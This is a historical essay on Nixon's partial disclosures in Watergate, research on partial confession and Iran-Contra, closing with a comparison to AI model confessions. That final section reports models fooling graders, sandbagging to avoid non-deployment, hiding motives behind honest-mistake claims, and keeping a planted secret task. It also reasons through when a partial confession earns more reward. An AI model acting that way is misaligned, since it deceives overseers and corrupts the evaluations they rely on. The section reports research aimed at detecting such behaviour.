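| 29 April 1974 | The edited transcripts and earlier material would give a complete account of his part | They began in September 1972 and left this day out |

Nixon may also have had some real concern about the Bay of Pigs. He told Haldeman that Hunt "knows too damn much" and returned to the subject more than once. But he raised it after approving the plan, as something for Haldeman to say. In the early afternoon he seems to have called it "the whole cover", though part of that sentence is unintelligible.

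### The statement of 5 August 1974

Nixon published transcripts of the three conversations twelve days after the Supreme Court's ruling. He conceded in the accompanying *Statement Announcing Availability of Additional Transcripts of Presidential Tape Recordings* that parts of them were "at variance with certain of my previous statements".

Nixon also admitted that he had listened to two of the three conversations in May, soon after promising that the edited transcripts would "tell it all". He had recognised that they presented "potential problems" but had not told his staff or his lawyers, so the lawyers argued his case before the Supreme Court in July without knowing what was on the tapes. He called his failure to tell them "a serious act of omission".

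Nixon's statement of August 5, 1974 came closer to a confession than any of his other partial disclosures. He identified the evidence, published it and accepted blame for having withheld it, but he still understated what it showed. He said that when he gave his instructions about the CIA he had "also discussed the political aspects" and had been aware of the "advantages" of limiting exposure of the campaign's people. By saying "also", he kept his national security explanation of May 1973 and made politics secondary. In the morning conversation of June 23, 1972, the political problem comes first, and the CIA is the means of solving it.

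Nixon asked readers to remember that the CIA had then found no conflict with its operations, and that he had told Gray on 6 July to press ahead. This was accurate but gave Nixon too much credit, because the plan had already failed by then. Gray had told Walters on 5 July that the interviews would proceed unless he received a written objection.

Nixon also maintained that he had insisted on a full investigation "when all the facts were brought to my attention". But the committee's transcripts, public by then, showed that when Dean brought him many of the facts, he told Dean to get the money for Hunt.

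### Congress and the resignation

The House Judiciary Committee had recommended impeachment before it saw the new transcripts. On 27 July it voted 27 to 11 for an article charging that Nixon had acted "personally and through his subordinates and agents" to obstruct the investigation, in the words of its report. It adopted two more articles over the next three days. Ten Republicans voted against all three, and several had complained on live television that the case lacked direct evidence.

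After 5 August all ten said they would support the article on obstruction. The Miller Center's *The Smoking Gun* (2023) describes large numbers of Republicans in Congress switching from defending Nixon to demanding that he resign or face removal. They had reason to feel personally deceived, since Nixon had just acknowledged that he had let them defend him on incomplete information.

Newspapers concentrated on what Nixon had known. An Associated Press report in The Michigan Daily's *Excerpts from Nixon tapes* (1974) began with the news that Nixon had heard within a week of the burglary that Mitchell might have known about the bugging in advance.

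Vice President Gerald Ford had repeatedly said that Nixon was not guilty of an impeachable offence. On 5 August, in *Statement by Vice President Gerald R. Ford* (Ford, 1974), he said that he had not read the transcripts and would not comment on them, but that repeating his earlier belief no longer served the public interest.

Nixon needed 34 senators to avoid conviction. On 7 August Scott, Rhodes and Senator Barry Goldwater, a leading conservative, told him he had fewer than 20. Nixon announced his resignation the next evening and left office on 9 August, before the full House could vote on impeachment. On 8 September Ford, now president, pardoned him for any federal crimes he had committed in office.

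### The trial

The pardon did not cover Nixon's aides, whose trial opened before Sirica on 1 October 1974. Only five of the seven men charged were still defendants. Prosecutors had dropped the case against Colson after he pleaded guilty to another charge, and Strachan's earlier immunity had complicated his prosecution. The five included Robert Mardian, a campaign official, and Kenneth Parkinson, a lawyer for the campaign.

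The main charge was a conspiracy to obstruct justice, make false statements and corrupt the work of the CIA, the FBI and the Justice Department. The indictment listed 45 acts committed to further it. Dean, Magruder and LaRue testified for the prosecution. The jurors also heard 30 White House recordings through headphones. They had transcripts to help them follow along, but Sirica told them to rely on what they heard.

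The recording of 22 March 1973 became Government Exhibit 16. Prosecutors played it as evidence of the cover-up because it captured Nixon and his advisers planning the Dean report, which was meant to keep senators from discovering the cover-up. In a conspiracy case, a jury can consider what one member said to advance the scheme as evidence against the others, so the jurors could use Ehrlichman's suggestions about the report as evidence against Mitchell, and Haldeman's as evidence against Ehrlichman.

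The jury reached its verdicts on 1 January 1975.

| Defendant | Verdict | Original sentence | Time in prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | Guilty of conspiracy, obstruction and three counts of lying to the grand jury or the Senate committee | Two and a half to eight years | 19 months |
| Haldeman | Guilty of conspiracy, obstruction and three counts of perjury before the Senate committee | Two and a half to eight years | 18 months |
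| Ehrlichman | Guilty of conspiracy, obstruction and two counts of lying to the grand jury | Two and a half to eight years | 18 months |
| Mardian | Guilty of conspiracy | Ten months to three years | None; the appeals court overturned the conviction |
| Parkinson | Not guilty | None | None |

Sirica later reduced the three longest sentences to between one and four years. Ehrlichman served his at the same time as a sentence for the Ellsberg break-in. Dean, who had pleaded guilty to conspiracy, spent about four months in custody.

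Mitchell, Haldeman and Ehrlichman appealed, and the D.C. Circuit upheld their convictions in October 1976, with one judge dissenting. The court noted that none of them had argued that the evidence was too weak to support the verdicts. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

### Was the June 23 plan about donors?

Nixon's defenders have continued to dispute what the recordings prove. In 1990, sixteen years after he resigned, his supporters offered visitors to his private library in California an edited version of the June 23 conversation. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the library had cut large portions of the passages about the CIA plan and used a narrator to connect what remained.

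Geoff Shepard, a lawyer on Nixon's White House staff who helped to defend him, is the most persistent critic of the standard account. *He Was Not a Crook*, Harvard Law School's profile of Shepard, summarises his view that the cover-up charges against Nixon were unfounded and that people have misread the June 23 tape.

On this reading, Haldeman wanted to protect campaign donors, not the people behind the burglary. Some of the donors were Democrats who had secretly given money to Nixon and would have been embarrassed if the FBI had published their names. Dean made a similar argument in a 2014 book about the tapes.

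Good evidence supports part of this. Haldeman began with the money and named Dahlberg and the Texans, and the appeals court accepted that some of the contributions had come from former Democratic supporters. The White House also expected prosecutors to convict the burglars anyway. In the afternoon Haldeman said the FBI did not need to continue because "they've already got their case" against the burglars. Nixon may well have wanted to stop one line of inquiry without preventing a trial.

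But that line of inquiry connected the burglars to Nixon's campaign. If the donors had only wanted privacy, Nixon would have had no reason to suggest that they blame the Cubans. Haldeman's example of the Miami film had nothing to do with donors, and the message to the FBI was to go no further into "this case". In his statement of 5 August, Nixon acknowledged that he had known the plan could limit exposure of people in his campaign, though revisionists can reply that he wrote it under pressure, two years later.

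The donor theory therefore weakens the claim that Nixon tried to shut down the whole investigation on 23 June. But it does not support his claim that he acted for national security, because protecting donors would also have been a political reason.

### Was the prosecution fair?

Shepard also alleges that prosecutors met privately with Sirica, withheld evidence that would have helped the defendants, and misled the grand jury about Nixon's part in paying Hunt. In 2018, at his request, a federal judge unsealed much of the "road map", the grand jury's summary of evidence for the House Judiciary Committee, according to the Nixon Foundation (2018). He has also used internal papers that members of the special prosecutor's staff took when they left.

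The Federalist Society's *Revealing Documents from the Watergate Prosecutions* (2022), an announcement for a panel that included Shepard, describes the question as whether the defendants received due process under the Fifth and Sixth Amendments. The question is serious because a judge who discussed a coming trial with only one side would have acted improperly, even if the defendants were guilty.

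Arnold Rochvarg, a law professor who had worked on Mardian's appeal, raises a more technical objection. In *Watergate, Multiple Conspiracies, and the White House Tapes* (2012), he asks whether the prosecutors proved a single conspiracy or as many as four: the Ellsberg break-in, the Watergate break-in, the cover-up and a separate White House conspiracy.

Whether the defendants had joined one conspiracy or several affected what the jury could hear. Courts sometimes compare conspiracies to chains or wheels. In a chain, such as smugglers supplying middlemen who supply dealers, everyone belongs to one conspiracy, even people who never meet. In a wheel, a central figure deals separately with people who have no connection with one another, and each deal is its own conspiracy. Prosecutors prefer a single conspiracy because it lets them use each defendant's words against the others. At the Watergate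 trial they spent more than three days on the Ellsberg break-in, though Ehrlichman was the only defendant who had authorised it.

Mitchell had some grounds for complaint. Courts also consider whether the supposed partners were working against each other, and by late March 1973 Nixon, Haldeman and Ehrlichman were planning to give Mitchell up to the prosecutors. A jury that heard them discuss him in his absence might have blamed him for a scheme directed partly against him. This objection is weak for the 22 March recording, because Mitchell was in the room and helped to plan the report.

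The appeals court rejected Mitchell's argument but overturned Mardian's conviction, ruling that Sirica should have tried him separately after his chief lawyer fell ill. This shows that the judges would correct at least one kind of unfairness, but they could not consider private meetings or documents that nobody had disclosed to them.

The convicted men might have deserved a new trial if Shepard could prove all his allegations, but the evidence that Nixon's disclosures were incomplete does not depend on how the prosecutors behaved. The White House made the recordings before there was a special prosecutor, and Nixon published the June 23 transcripts and admitted that he had withheld them.

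### The Justice Department review and the proposed pardons

Shepard asked the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, to examine the Watergate prosecutors. The office turned him down in 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Watergate revised* quotes him complaining that "nobody cares" and that Republicans had long ago accepted what happened to Nixon.

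Shepard found a more receptive audience during Donald Trump's second term. *Decades After Watergate, Justice Department Reviews Whether Nixon Got a Raw Deal* (Wegmann and Gurman, 2026), published in the *Wall Street Journal* on 1 October 2026, reported that the department was reviewing whether the special prosecutor's office had committed misconduct. A senior official had invited Shepard to address the same office, and Shepard gave a two-hour presentation called "Watergate As Lawfare". That summer, Vice President JD Vance had compared Nixon's fall with the investigations of Trump and said, "There is a parallel."

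The department disputed the description. A spokeswoman told the Daily Beast that the presentation "does not constitute an investigation" (Fiallo, 2026, *Trump’s DOJ Launches Crackpot Bid to Clear Nixon*). Her statement and the *Journal*'s report can both be true, since officials can review old claims without opening a formal case. Fiallo also noted the long-standing consensus among historians that Nixon was right to resign. Five days later, one of the original House investigators attacked the review in a public radio item, KLCC's *Former congresswoman who investigated Nixon blasts DOJ review of Watergate* (2026).

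On 27 November Latchem and Neal (2026), in *Trump DOJ’s Secret Watergate Pardon Plot Revealed*, described newly released emails in which Justice Department officials considered clemency for about 90 Watergate defendants. They reported that Shepard had proposed in July 2025 an Oval Office ceremony at which an official would apologise to Nixon's family and Trump would pardon "all Watergate defendants except John Dean".

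The plan would have forgiven those who kept the secret, or tried to, but not the witness who did most to reveal it. However, it did not exclude Magruder and LaRue, who had also testified for the prosecution.

In the emails, Neil McCabe, an adviser to the department's pardon attorney, also wrote that the petition had to appear to come "organically from the outside", according to *Trump's pardon office weighed mass Watergate clemency with one glaring exception* (Gettys, 2026). Shepard had already filed a petition. The Nixon Foundation called the effort his personal project, but he had kept its acting president informed, and the acting president had replied, "What a development!"

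Pardons would not settle whether the trials were fair. The Department of Justice's *Pardon After Completion of Sentence* describes a pardon as "an expression of forgiveness". It also says that the department does not generally process applications for people who have died, which would include Mitchell, Haldeman and Ehrlichman. The pardon attorney was still pressing for a recommendation in February 2026 but left the department in August. There is no evidence that Trump approved the plan, and Gettys found no Watergate defendants on the administration's published clemency list.

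## 1981 to the present: research on when partial disclosure works

Marchetti wrote in 1978 that limited hangouts usually worked, but he had no evidence. In 1981 economists began to work out mathematically when people benefit from withholding part of the truth, and psychologists have since run experiments on partial confessions and early admissions. The economists mostly wrote about sellers and company managers, and the psychologists mostly studied students and people recruited online. Their results still help explain why some of Nixon's partial disclosures held up for months before they failed.

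### Why silence can give everything away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), Grossman asked whether a seller with no competitors would ever admit his product was poor. He assumed the seller could be vague or silent but could not lie, because the buyer could check any specific claim after the sale.

His example was a box that might hold from zero to 100 apples. If the seller says it holds at least six, it must hold exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the box must be empty. Buyers therefore assume the worst that fits what the seller has told them, and he may as well tell them the truth.

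Economists call this result unravelling, because disclosure spreads step by step from the speakers with the best news to those with the worst. Suppose an official's wrongdoing has five equally likely levels, from 0 (none) to 4 (most serious), and he can prove his level if he chooses. The public judges a silent official by the average level of all officials who would stay silent.

| Step | Levels still silent | What silence suggests | Who now does better by speaking |
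|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Nobody |

By the last step, only the worst offender has a reason to keep quiet, so his silence amounts to a confession. Smith makes the same point with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, and lists a president's tax returns and "pleading the 5th" among the cases the theory might cover. In March 1973, Nixon wanted closed hearings to spare his aides "guilt by the Fifth Amendment".

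In *Good News and Bad News*, published the same year as Grossman's paper, Milgrom analysed a salesman who has several pieces of information about a product and can report or conceal each one. He too found that the salesman reveals everything that matters, because the buyer suspects that anything withheld is unfavourable. But he pointed out that this result requires the buyer to be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

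On 22 March 1973, Nixon practised claiming full disclosure, saying, "This is everything we know, Mr. Senator." The senators could check some of the facts in a report from Dean, but had no direct way to check whether it was complete.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst one he has heard. The report planned for the Senate would have admitted the Segretti affair and almost nothing else. A senator who reasoned like Milgrom's buyer would have correctly concluded that whatever the White House had left out was at least as bad.

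Some claims are too hard to check even after a sale. For these, Grossman looked at warranties, which make a seller pay if the product breaks down. He showed that when a seller offers less than a full warranty, rational buyers conclude that he is trying to mislead them. An oath works in roughly the same way, because a witness who lies risks prison. Under the March plan, Dean would have written the report but would have been the only aide excused from testifying, so his report would have been like a product sold without a warranty.

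### When the audience does not know what the speaker knows

People often stay silent without everyone assuming the worst. Company managers, for example, do not always publish their forecasts of annual earnings, although the figures would affect the share price. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two explanations. The one relevant to Watergate is that investors may not know whether the manager has any information to disclose. A manager who has none cannot prove it, so one with bad news can stay silent and seem to have none either.

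A simple case shows how much protection this gives. Suppose the news is worth anywhere from 0 (the worst for the speaker) to 1 (the best), with every value equally likely, and the speaker is informed with probability p. He cannot lie, but he withholds any news worth less than a threshold x.

The audience hears silence from two groups:

- Uninformed speakers, with probability 1 − p. Their news would be worth ½ on average.
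- Informed speakers with news below x, with probability px. Their news is worth x/2 on average.

The audience's best estimate after hearing nothing is the weighted average of the two. A speaker whose news is worth exactly x gains nothing by either speaking or keeping quiet, so x must equal that estimate:

x = [(1 − p)/2 + px²/2] / [(1 − p) + px]

This simplifies to x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)). Smith proves that there is always exactly one such threshold and that it is below the average value of the news.

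| Probability that the speaker is informed | Threshold below which he stays silent | Share of silent speakers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

If the audience thinks there is an even chance that the speaker knows nothing, a speaker who hides the worst possible news is treated as if his news were worth 0.41. If the audience thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that he is informed, that value falls to 0.24. If the audience is certain that he is informed, it falls to zero and speakers disclose everything, as before.

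Nixon's defence relied on this kind of doubt. He told the country on 30 April 1973 that aides had hidden the facts from him, and as long as that was plausible, people could not treat his silence about the cover-up as an admission. Baker's question about what the president knew, and when he knew it, was in effect an attempt to estimate p. Dean's testimony and Butterfield's description of how closely Haldeman worked with Nixon both raised the estimate. The conversation of 23 June 1972 left no doubt that Nixon had known about the plan to use the CIA.

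Dye's model fits Nixon imperfectly. In the model, an uninformed manager is only average, but an uninformed president would have been innocent of the cover-up, so Nixon gained more by appearing ignorant than a manager would. He also took a bigger risk, because he repeatedly said he had not known, whereas Dye's manager says nothing. The recordings took away Nixon's excuse and showed that he had lied.

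### When telling the truth is expensive

People also keep quiet because disclosure can be costly. Smith describes models by Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) in which a company pays a fixed cost to disclose, for instance because competitors will use the information. If the value of the news is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the company withholds anything worth less than twice the cost. At a cost of 0.2, it withholds news worth less than 0.4, and investors value the company at 0.2 when it stays silent. At a cost of 0.5 or more, it never discloses anything.

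Watergate partly fits this category. On 21 March 1973 Nixon said that he could take a month of bad publicity but did not want any criminal liability. Investors in these models do not assume the very worst about a silent company, because they know that one with fairly good news may also find disclosure too expensive. Similarly, an aide who had done little wrong might have kept quiet to protect Mitchell. Haldeman complained that this kind of silence made him and Chapin look guilty.

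Smith notes that the models are often criticized for assuming that disclosure costs a company the same amount whatever it reveals. In Watergate, some disclosures threatened far more damage than others. Admitting Segretti's tricks would have embarrassed Chapin, but admitting the payments to the defendants could have sent four men to prison. Such differences make partial disclosure look attractive, because the speaker can release the less damaging facts and withhold the more damaging ones. Nixon and his advisers tried roughly that, but the facts they released led investigators to witnesses who knew the more damaging ones. Neither model includes this effect.

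According to Smith, managers also publish forecasts of poor results more often than voluntary disclosure models predict, possibly because they want a reputation for candour or fear that shareholders will sue them for hiding a loss. Someone who expects to face the same audience again has more to lose from an omission than a seller who will never see the buyer again.

### Do people see through silence?

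Unravelling also requires an audience that draws the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. A sender learned a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a high one.

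In theory, a receiver who sees no number should guess 1. In the experiment, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence and guessed too high, which rewarded senders for hiding low numbers. For example, if senders hid every 1 and 2, the hidden numbers would average 1.5, so a guess of 2.5 would be one point too high on average.

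Jin and colleagues also asked players what they expected. The senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average and closely matched how much they withheld. So the senders who hid low numbers had correctly judged that their audience was too trusting.

The receivers' mistake depended on a lack of repeated feedback. Someone who learns after every round what the silent sender was hiding can become more suspicious. Voters in 1972 had little such feedback. By the spring of 1974 they had heard Ziegler call his own denials "inoperative" and had learned about two missing recordings and an 18½-minute erasure.

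The game was much simpler than politics, since receivers knew that the sender had a number and that larger numbers were better for him. Voters often don't know that there is a secret, so they are probably even less suspicious than the receivers were, at least until someone alerts them to it.

### Confessing to part of it

Peer, Acquisti and Shalvi (2014), in *I cheated, but only a little*, studied people who had done something wrong and had a chance to admit it. In the main task, participants predicted ten coin tosses and reported how many they had got right. They received a small payment for each correct prediction they reported, so they could earn more by exaggerating. Some later had a chance to confess. Someone who had guessed four tosses correctly and claimed ten could stick to that claim, admit the true score, or confess only partly by saying it was seven.

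In experiments with more than 4,000 people, Peer and colleagues found that partial confessions were common, especially among those who had cheated as much as the game allowed. People correctly expected a partial confession to be more believable than no confession.

Participants did not foresee how they would feel afterwards. Those who confessed to part of their cheating felt worse than those who confessed fully or admitted nothing. The same pattern appeared when people were asked about confessions in their everyday lives. One likely explanation is that a partial confession reminds people of what they did without letting them feel they have put it right.

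The finding about credibility supports Ehrlichman's instinct in March 1973 that a report would do Nixon more good than silence. It also makes it less surprising that the men with the most to hide were drawn to a partial admission. But the cheaters in the experiments risked almost nothing, and they didn't face cross-examination or friends who had been offered immunity. The experiments measured how believable a partial confession is when people first hear it, while Nixon's had to remain believable through months of investigation.

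The tapes show little sign that guilt troubled Nixon's advisers in March, though Dean thought it troubled Sloan. Unease after a partial confession may matter more for a group than for one person, because if every participant feels it, at least one may eventually want to confess the rest.

### Admitting bad news first

Lawyers sometimes reveal a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can. Psychologists call this stealing thunder, and mock-trial experiments since the early 1990s have generally found that it makes the fact less harmful. The person who makes the admission seems more credible.

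*Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* used experiments with mock jurors to examine why disclosing damaging evidence before the opponent does can work. The tactic succeeded even when the lawyer did not play the evidence down. Jurors who heard the evidence from the defense first reinterpreted it as less damaging, whether or not the opposing lawyer also brought it up. But the benefit disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the defense was using a tactic.

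Companies seem to face the same limit. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that an organisation benefited from announcing its own crisis before the media could, as long as people were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them.

Partial disclosure is especially vulnerable to this problem because an opponent who finds the missing part can use it to show that the admission was tactical. The audience may then reconsider the facts it had been inclined to excuse. By the time Nixon appeared on television beside a stack of binders in April 1974, he could hardly hide that he was trying to persuade people. He was also answering a subpoena, so he could no longer gain the advantage of disclosing first.

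In *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (2024), Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Nguyen and others in which detailed confessions helped a wrongdoer's reputation more than vague ones. They asked whether someone could get a similar benefit by talking about the confession instead of the offence.

In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about Brian Wallace, a fictional politician who campaigned against corruption and whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. Some learned this from an oversight committee and others from Wallace himself. In some versions, Wallace also said he was coming forward because he did not want to break the public's trust. In others, he said his team had investigated extensively to find the illegal money.

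Neither addition told the students anything substantial about the offence. Yet they thought Wallace had considered the morality of the case more carefully when he gave his reasons (6.28 on a nine-point scale) or described the investigation (6.46) than when he simply admitted the donation (4.93). When Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues combined six experiments, they found that both kinds of explanation made wrongdoers seem more trustworthy and credible, though not more expert.

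Nixon used both. In August 1972 he cited "a complete investigation" by Dean, and in April 1973 he said he had personally taken charge of finding out the truth. These claims may well have made him more believable at the time. But the first was false, and the second left out what he had done after 21 March. The students never learned whether Wallace's investigation had taken place, so the experiment cannot show how they would have reacted to learning that it had not.

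Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues also warn that the true reason for a confession can be unflattering, as when a subordinate has threatened to go public. Nixon's statement of 5 August 1974 had that weakness because he released the June 23 transcripts after the Supreme Court had ordered him to surrender the tapes.

Experiments on false denials give some idea of what happens when facts withheld from a partial disclosure come out. When a company denied responsibility for its managers' misconduct and then turned out to be responsible, people grew angrier and its reputation suffered more. Exposure might do less harm after a partial confession, because the confession contains at least some truth. But Nixon's statement of 22 May 1973 combined an admission with seven denials, and a reader who found one denial false had reason to doubt the admission too.

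### Three of Nixon's attempts

The research suggests that a partial disclosure should last longest when the speaker can plausibly claim ignorance, few people can check the story, and the audience has not caught him deceiving them before. Nixon's position on all three worsened over twenty months.

| | Statement of 29 August 1972 | Plan of 22 March 1973 | Edited transcripts of April 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|
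| Could Nixon plausibly claim ignorance? | Yes | Yes, to anyone who had not heard the tapes | Hardly, since he had recordings of what his aides told him |
| Who could check the account? | Prosecutors, whose witnesses were lying to them | A Senate committee that could demand testimony | A House committee that already had some of the tapes |
| Had earlier accounts proved false? | Few that the public could be sure of | Yes: a jury had convicted two campaign officials | Yes, many |
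| What happened? | It survived the election | Nixon abandoned it after a day | Republican leaders and newspapers turned on him |

The comparison is only suggestive. Nixon was popular in 1972 and facing a weak opponent, so his August statement might have survived however he had worded it. The March plan never reached the senators. Still, the August statement lasted the longest of the three even though it contained the boldest falsehood, that Dean had investigated and cleared the staff. The transcripts contained the most truth and did Nixon the most immediate damage. The honesty of each disclosure seems to have mattered less than what its audience already knew and could find out.

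The economic models are also weakest here as a description of Watergate, because the speaker in them is one person who controls the information. Nixon shared his secrets with a dozen people, and once they began competing for immunity, he no longer decided what came out.

### The successes nobody hears about

A sceptic could object that Watergate is famous because the cover-up failed, and that partial disclosure would look much more effective if we counted the cases where it worked and nobody found out.

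Historians cannot tell from exposed scandals alone how often partial disclosure works, and an estimate based on them could be far off. Suppose investigators have exposed 30 partial disclosures. If they expose nine out of ten, officials made about 33 in all and got away with three. If they expose only one in ten, officials made 300 and got away with 270. Historians would see the same 30 failures in both cases.

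The objection also affects which causes seem important. Almost every well-documented case includes a leaked record or a witness who talked, because that is how it came to be documented. Watergate therefore doesn't show that conspirators usually talk, since there may be many groups whose members never did.

Experiments avoid part of this problem. Jin and colleagues knew every number that a sender had withheld, even when the receiver was fooled, and they found that hiding bad news often benefited the sender. This supports the sceptic, at least for audiences who get little feedback. But the game ended after each guess, so it cannot show how long a secret lasts once people start looking for it.

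The Watergate containment effort also succeeded if its aim was to get through the election. It held for nine months, during which Nixon won 49 states. Nixon's recordings make it possible to trace why later attempts failed, but not to tell how common such failures are.

### Iran-Contra

Iran-Contra is a useful comparison because a partial admission protected a president for years and later investigators documented what the admission had left out. In 1985 and 1986, Ronald Reagan's administration secretly sold weapons to Iran, partly hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. Oliver North, a member of the National Security Council staff, used some of the profits to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, even though Congress had prohibited military aid to them.

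A Lebanese magazine revealed the arms sales in early November 1986. In his first response, on television on 13 November, Reagan said that the shipments had been small and that he had not traded arms for hostages. Much of the public did not believe him.

Edwin Meese, the attorney general, then began a brief inquiry. On 22 November his assistants found a memorandum in North's office that mentioned the money for the Contras. Three days later Reagan and Meese announced the diversion of funds, before any reporter had discovered it. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, resigned and Reagan dismissed North. Meese said the president had not known about the diversion.

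Reagan still suffered immediate damage after the announcement. His approval in Gallup's polls fell from 63 per cent in late October to 47 per cent in early December, and reached 40 per cent in February 1987. But the investigations now concentrated on whether he had known about the diversion, and Poindexter testified in July 1987 that he had deliberately kept it from Reagan. Reagan finished his second term, and his Gallup approval was back at 63 per cent at the end of 1988.

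Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel who investigated the affair, later concluded that the administration had also withheld information about a shipment in November 1985. Before Reagan signed a formal authorisation for the sales, Israel had sent American-made Hawk missiles to Iran with help from the CIA. The shipment may have been illegal. On 24 November 1986 Meese told Reagan's senior advisers that the president had not known of it at the time. According to Walsh's final report, completed in 1993, several people in the room knew otherwise and did not correct him. Meese disputed Walsh's account.

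Some of Walsh's best evidence came from the notes of Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary. Investigators did not find them until about five years after the announcement. A grand jury indicted Weinberger in June 1992. President George H. W. Bush, who had been Reagan's vice president, pardoned him that December, before his trial.

If Walsh was right, Reagan's advisers revealed the more sensational secret and held back one that could have involved the president in a crime. North argued in his memoirs that the diversion had helped the White House by drawing attention away from what Reagan and his advisers had approved. That would fit Marchetti's description well, but it is harder to show that anyone planned it, since Meese had good reason to announce the diversion quickly whether or not he was hiding anything else.

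Several differences from Watergate probably helped Reagan. He had no taping system that could show what he knew. A commission led by the former senator John Tower criticised him for paying too little attention to his staff, which embarrassed him but made his ignorance more believable. Poindexter accepted the blame, while Dean had refused to. Reagan also gave investigators far more than Nixon had, including extracts from his diary. In March 1987 he admitted on television that the evidence showed an exchange of arms for hostages.

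That last admission makes it hard to tell how much withholding facts helped Reagan recover, since he may have recovered because he eventually conceded a good deal. Walsh also found no credible evidence that Reagan had broken any criminal law, so the facts his advisers withheld may never have been as dangerous to him as the June 23 conversation was to Nixon.

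## 2025 and 2026: what the case can teach about partial confessions by AI models

Since 2025 researchers have been training language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to report their own misconduct. These models can also write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and their developers sometimes find that one has cheated on a test, ignored an instruction or claimed to have done work it had not done. When a model admits to some of this, the developers have to judge whether the admission is candid or leaves out something worse. The senators would have faced much the same problem if Dean's report had reached them in 1973.

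Researchers who study model confessions do not seem to have compared them with Watergate or with limited hangouts, so the comparison here is not based on published work. They use "confess" to mean that a model produces a report stating that it broke its instructions or acted deceptively, and they do not imply that it feels guilt or fear.

### How OpenAI trains confessions

Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a grading program scores a model's answers and the model becomes more likely to produce answers that score well. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes adding a second stage, in which the model is asked for a confession after it answers. The confession must list every instruction the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and mention any doubts or difficult decisions.

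A separate grader scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score has no effect on the score for the original answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps any reward it gained by cheating and gets more for admitting it. The use immunity that Ervin's committee gave Dean was a similar but less generous arrangement.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that the method should work because admitting to a cheat is usually easier than inventing a convincing lie about it. In one experiment, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled sentences of other lengths "(12)" and "(18)", which fooled a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model reported that it had failed. As training went on, the grader caught fewer failures in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, even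 though the same weak grader was scoring them.

OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in 4.4 per cent of all answers. The share of violations it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9 per cent if it broke them half the time, and 22 per cent if it broke them a fifth of the time.

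OpenAI says most of these failures came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake. The company calls the work a proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

### When it pays to confess to less

A full confession earns the reward if the grader can verify it, but so does one that leaves out the cheating if the grader misses the omission. Barak and colleagues point out that confessing fully can therefore earn more reward on average even when the grader is quite easy to fool. If the grader misses half of all omissions, for example, it only has to accept more than half of the full confessions.

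By the same reasoning, a model can sometimes earn more reward by confessing only in part. Suppose its sabotage is so subtle that the grader would overlook it 99 per cent of the time, and so complicated that the grader would reject a true explanation of it 10 per cent of the time. The model would earn the reward with probability 0.99 if it admitted a few trivial faults and left out the sabotage, but with probability 0.90 if it explained everything. These numbers are invented, but in general a partial confession is more likely to be rewarded when the grader is less likely to notice the omission than to reject the full explanation.

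Developers could respond by punishing any omission they discovered. In this example, the penalty would have to be more than nine times the reward to make full confession the better option. But developers would then also punish models that left something out because they did not know about it.

One test by Barak and colleagues, on sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), produced confessions that look like limited hangouts. The model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the confessions marked as failures, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say it did so to stay below the limit. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern called "intent sanitization", in which a model admits an act but presents a harmful purpose as an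 honest mistake.

On 22 May 1973, Nixon admitted limiting the FBI's investigation but gave national security as his reason. Anyone who checks only whether the act took place will count such a partial confession as honest.

The sandbagging confessions may have been less calculated than Nixon's statement, since the form is mainly about which instructions an answer failed to follow and has no obvious place for a motive. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess honestly to the questions developers ask, "but not to questions we did not know to ask for".

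### Secrets that researchers planted

Researchers need to know the whole truth to measure what a confession leaves out, so they often plant the secret themselves. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an ordinary task and a secret one. In one case, it had to organise a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. They instructed it to keep the secret task confidential, and it always denied having a hidden objective when asked.

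They then trained a copy of the model on 770 short exchanges. In each one it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully stated whether its answer had been correct. The model learned by imitating these examples, without any reward for honesty, and none of them involved a secret objective. Yet when the trained copy had a secret objective, it admitted this almost every time, and it falsely confessed in no more than 1 per cent of the cases where it had none.

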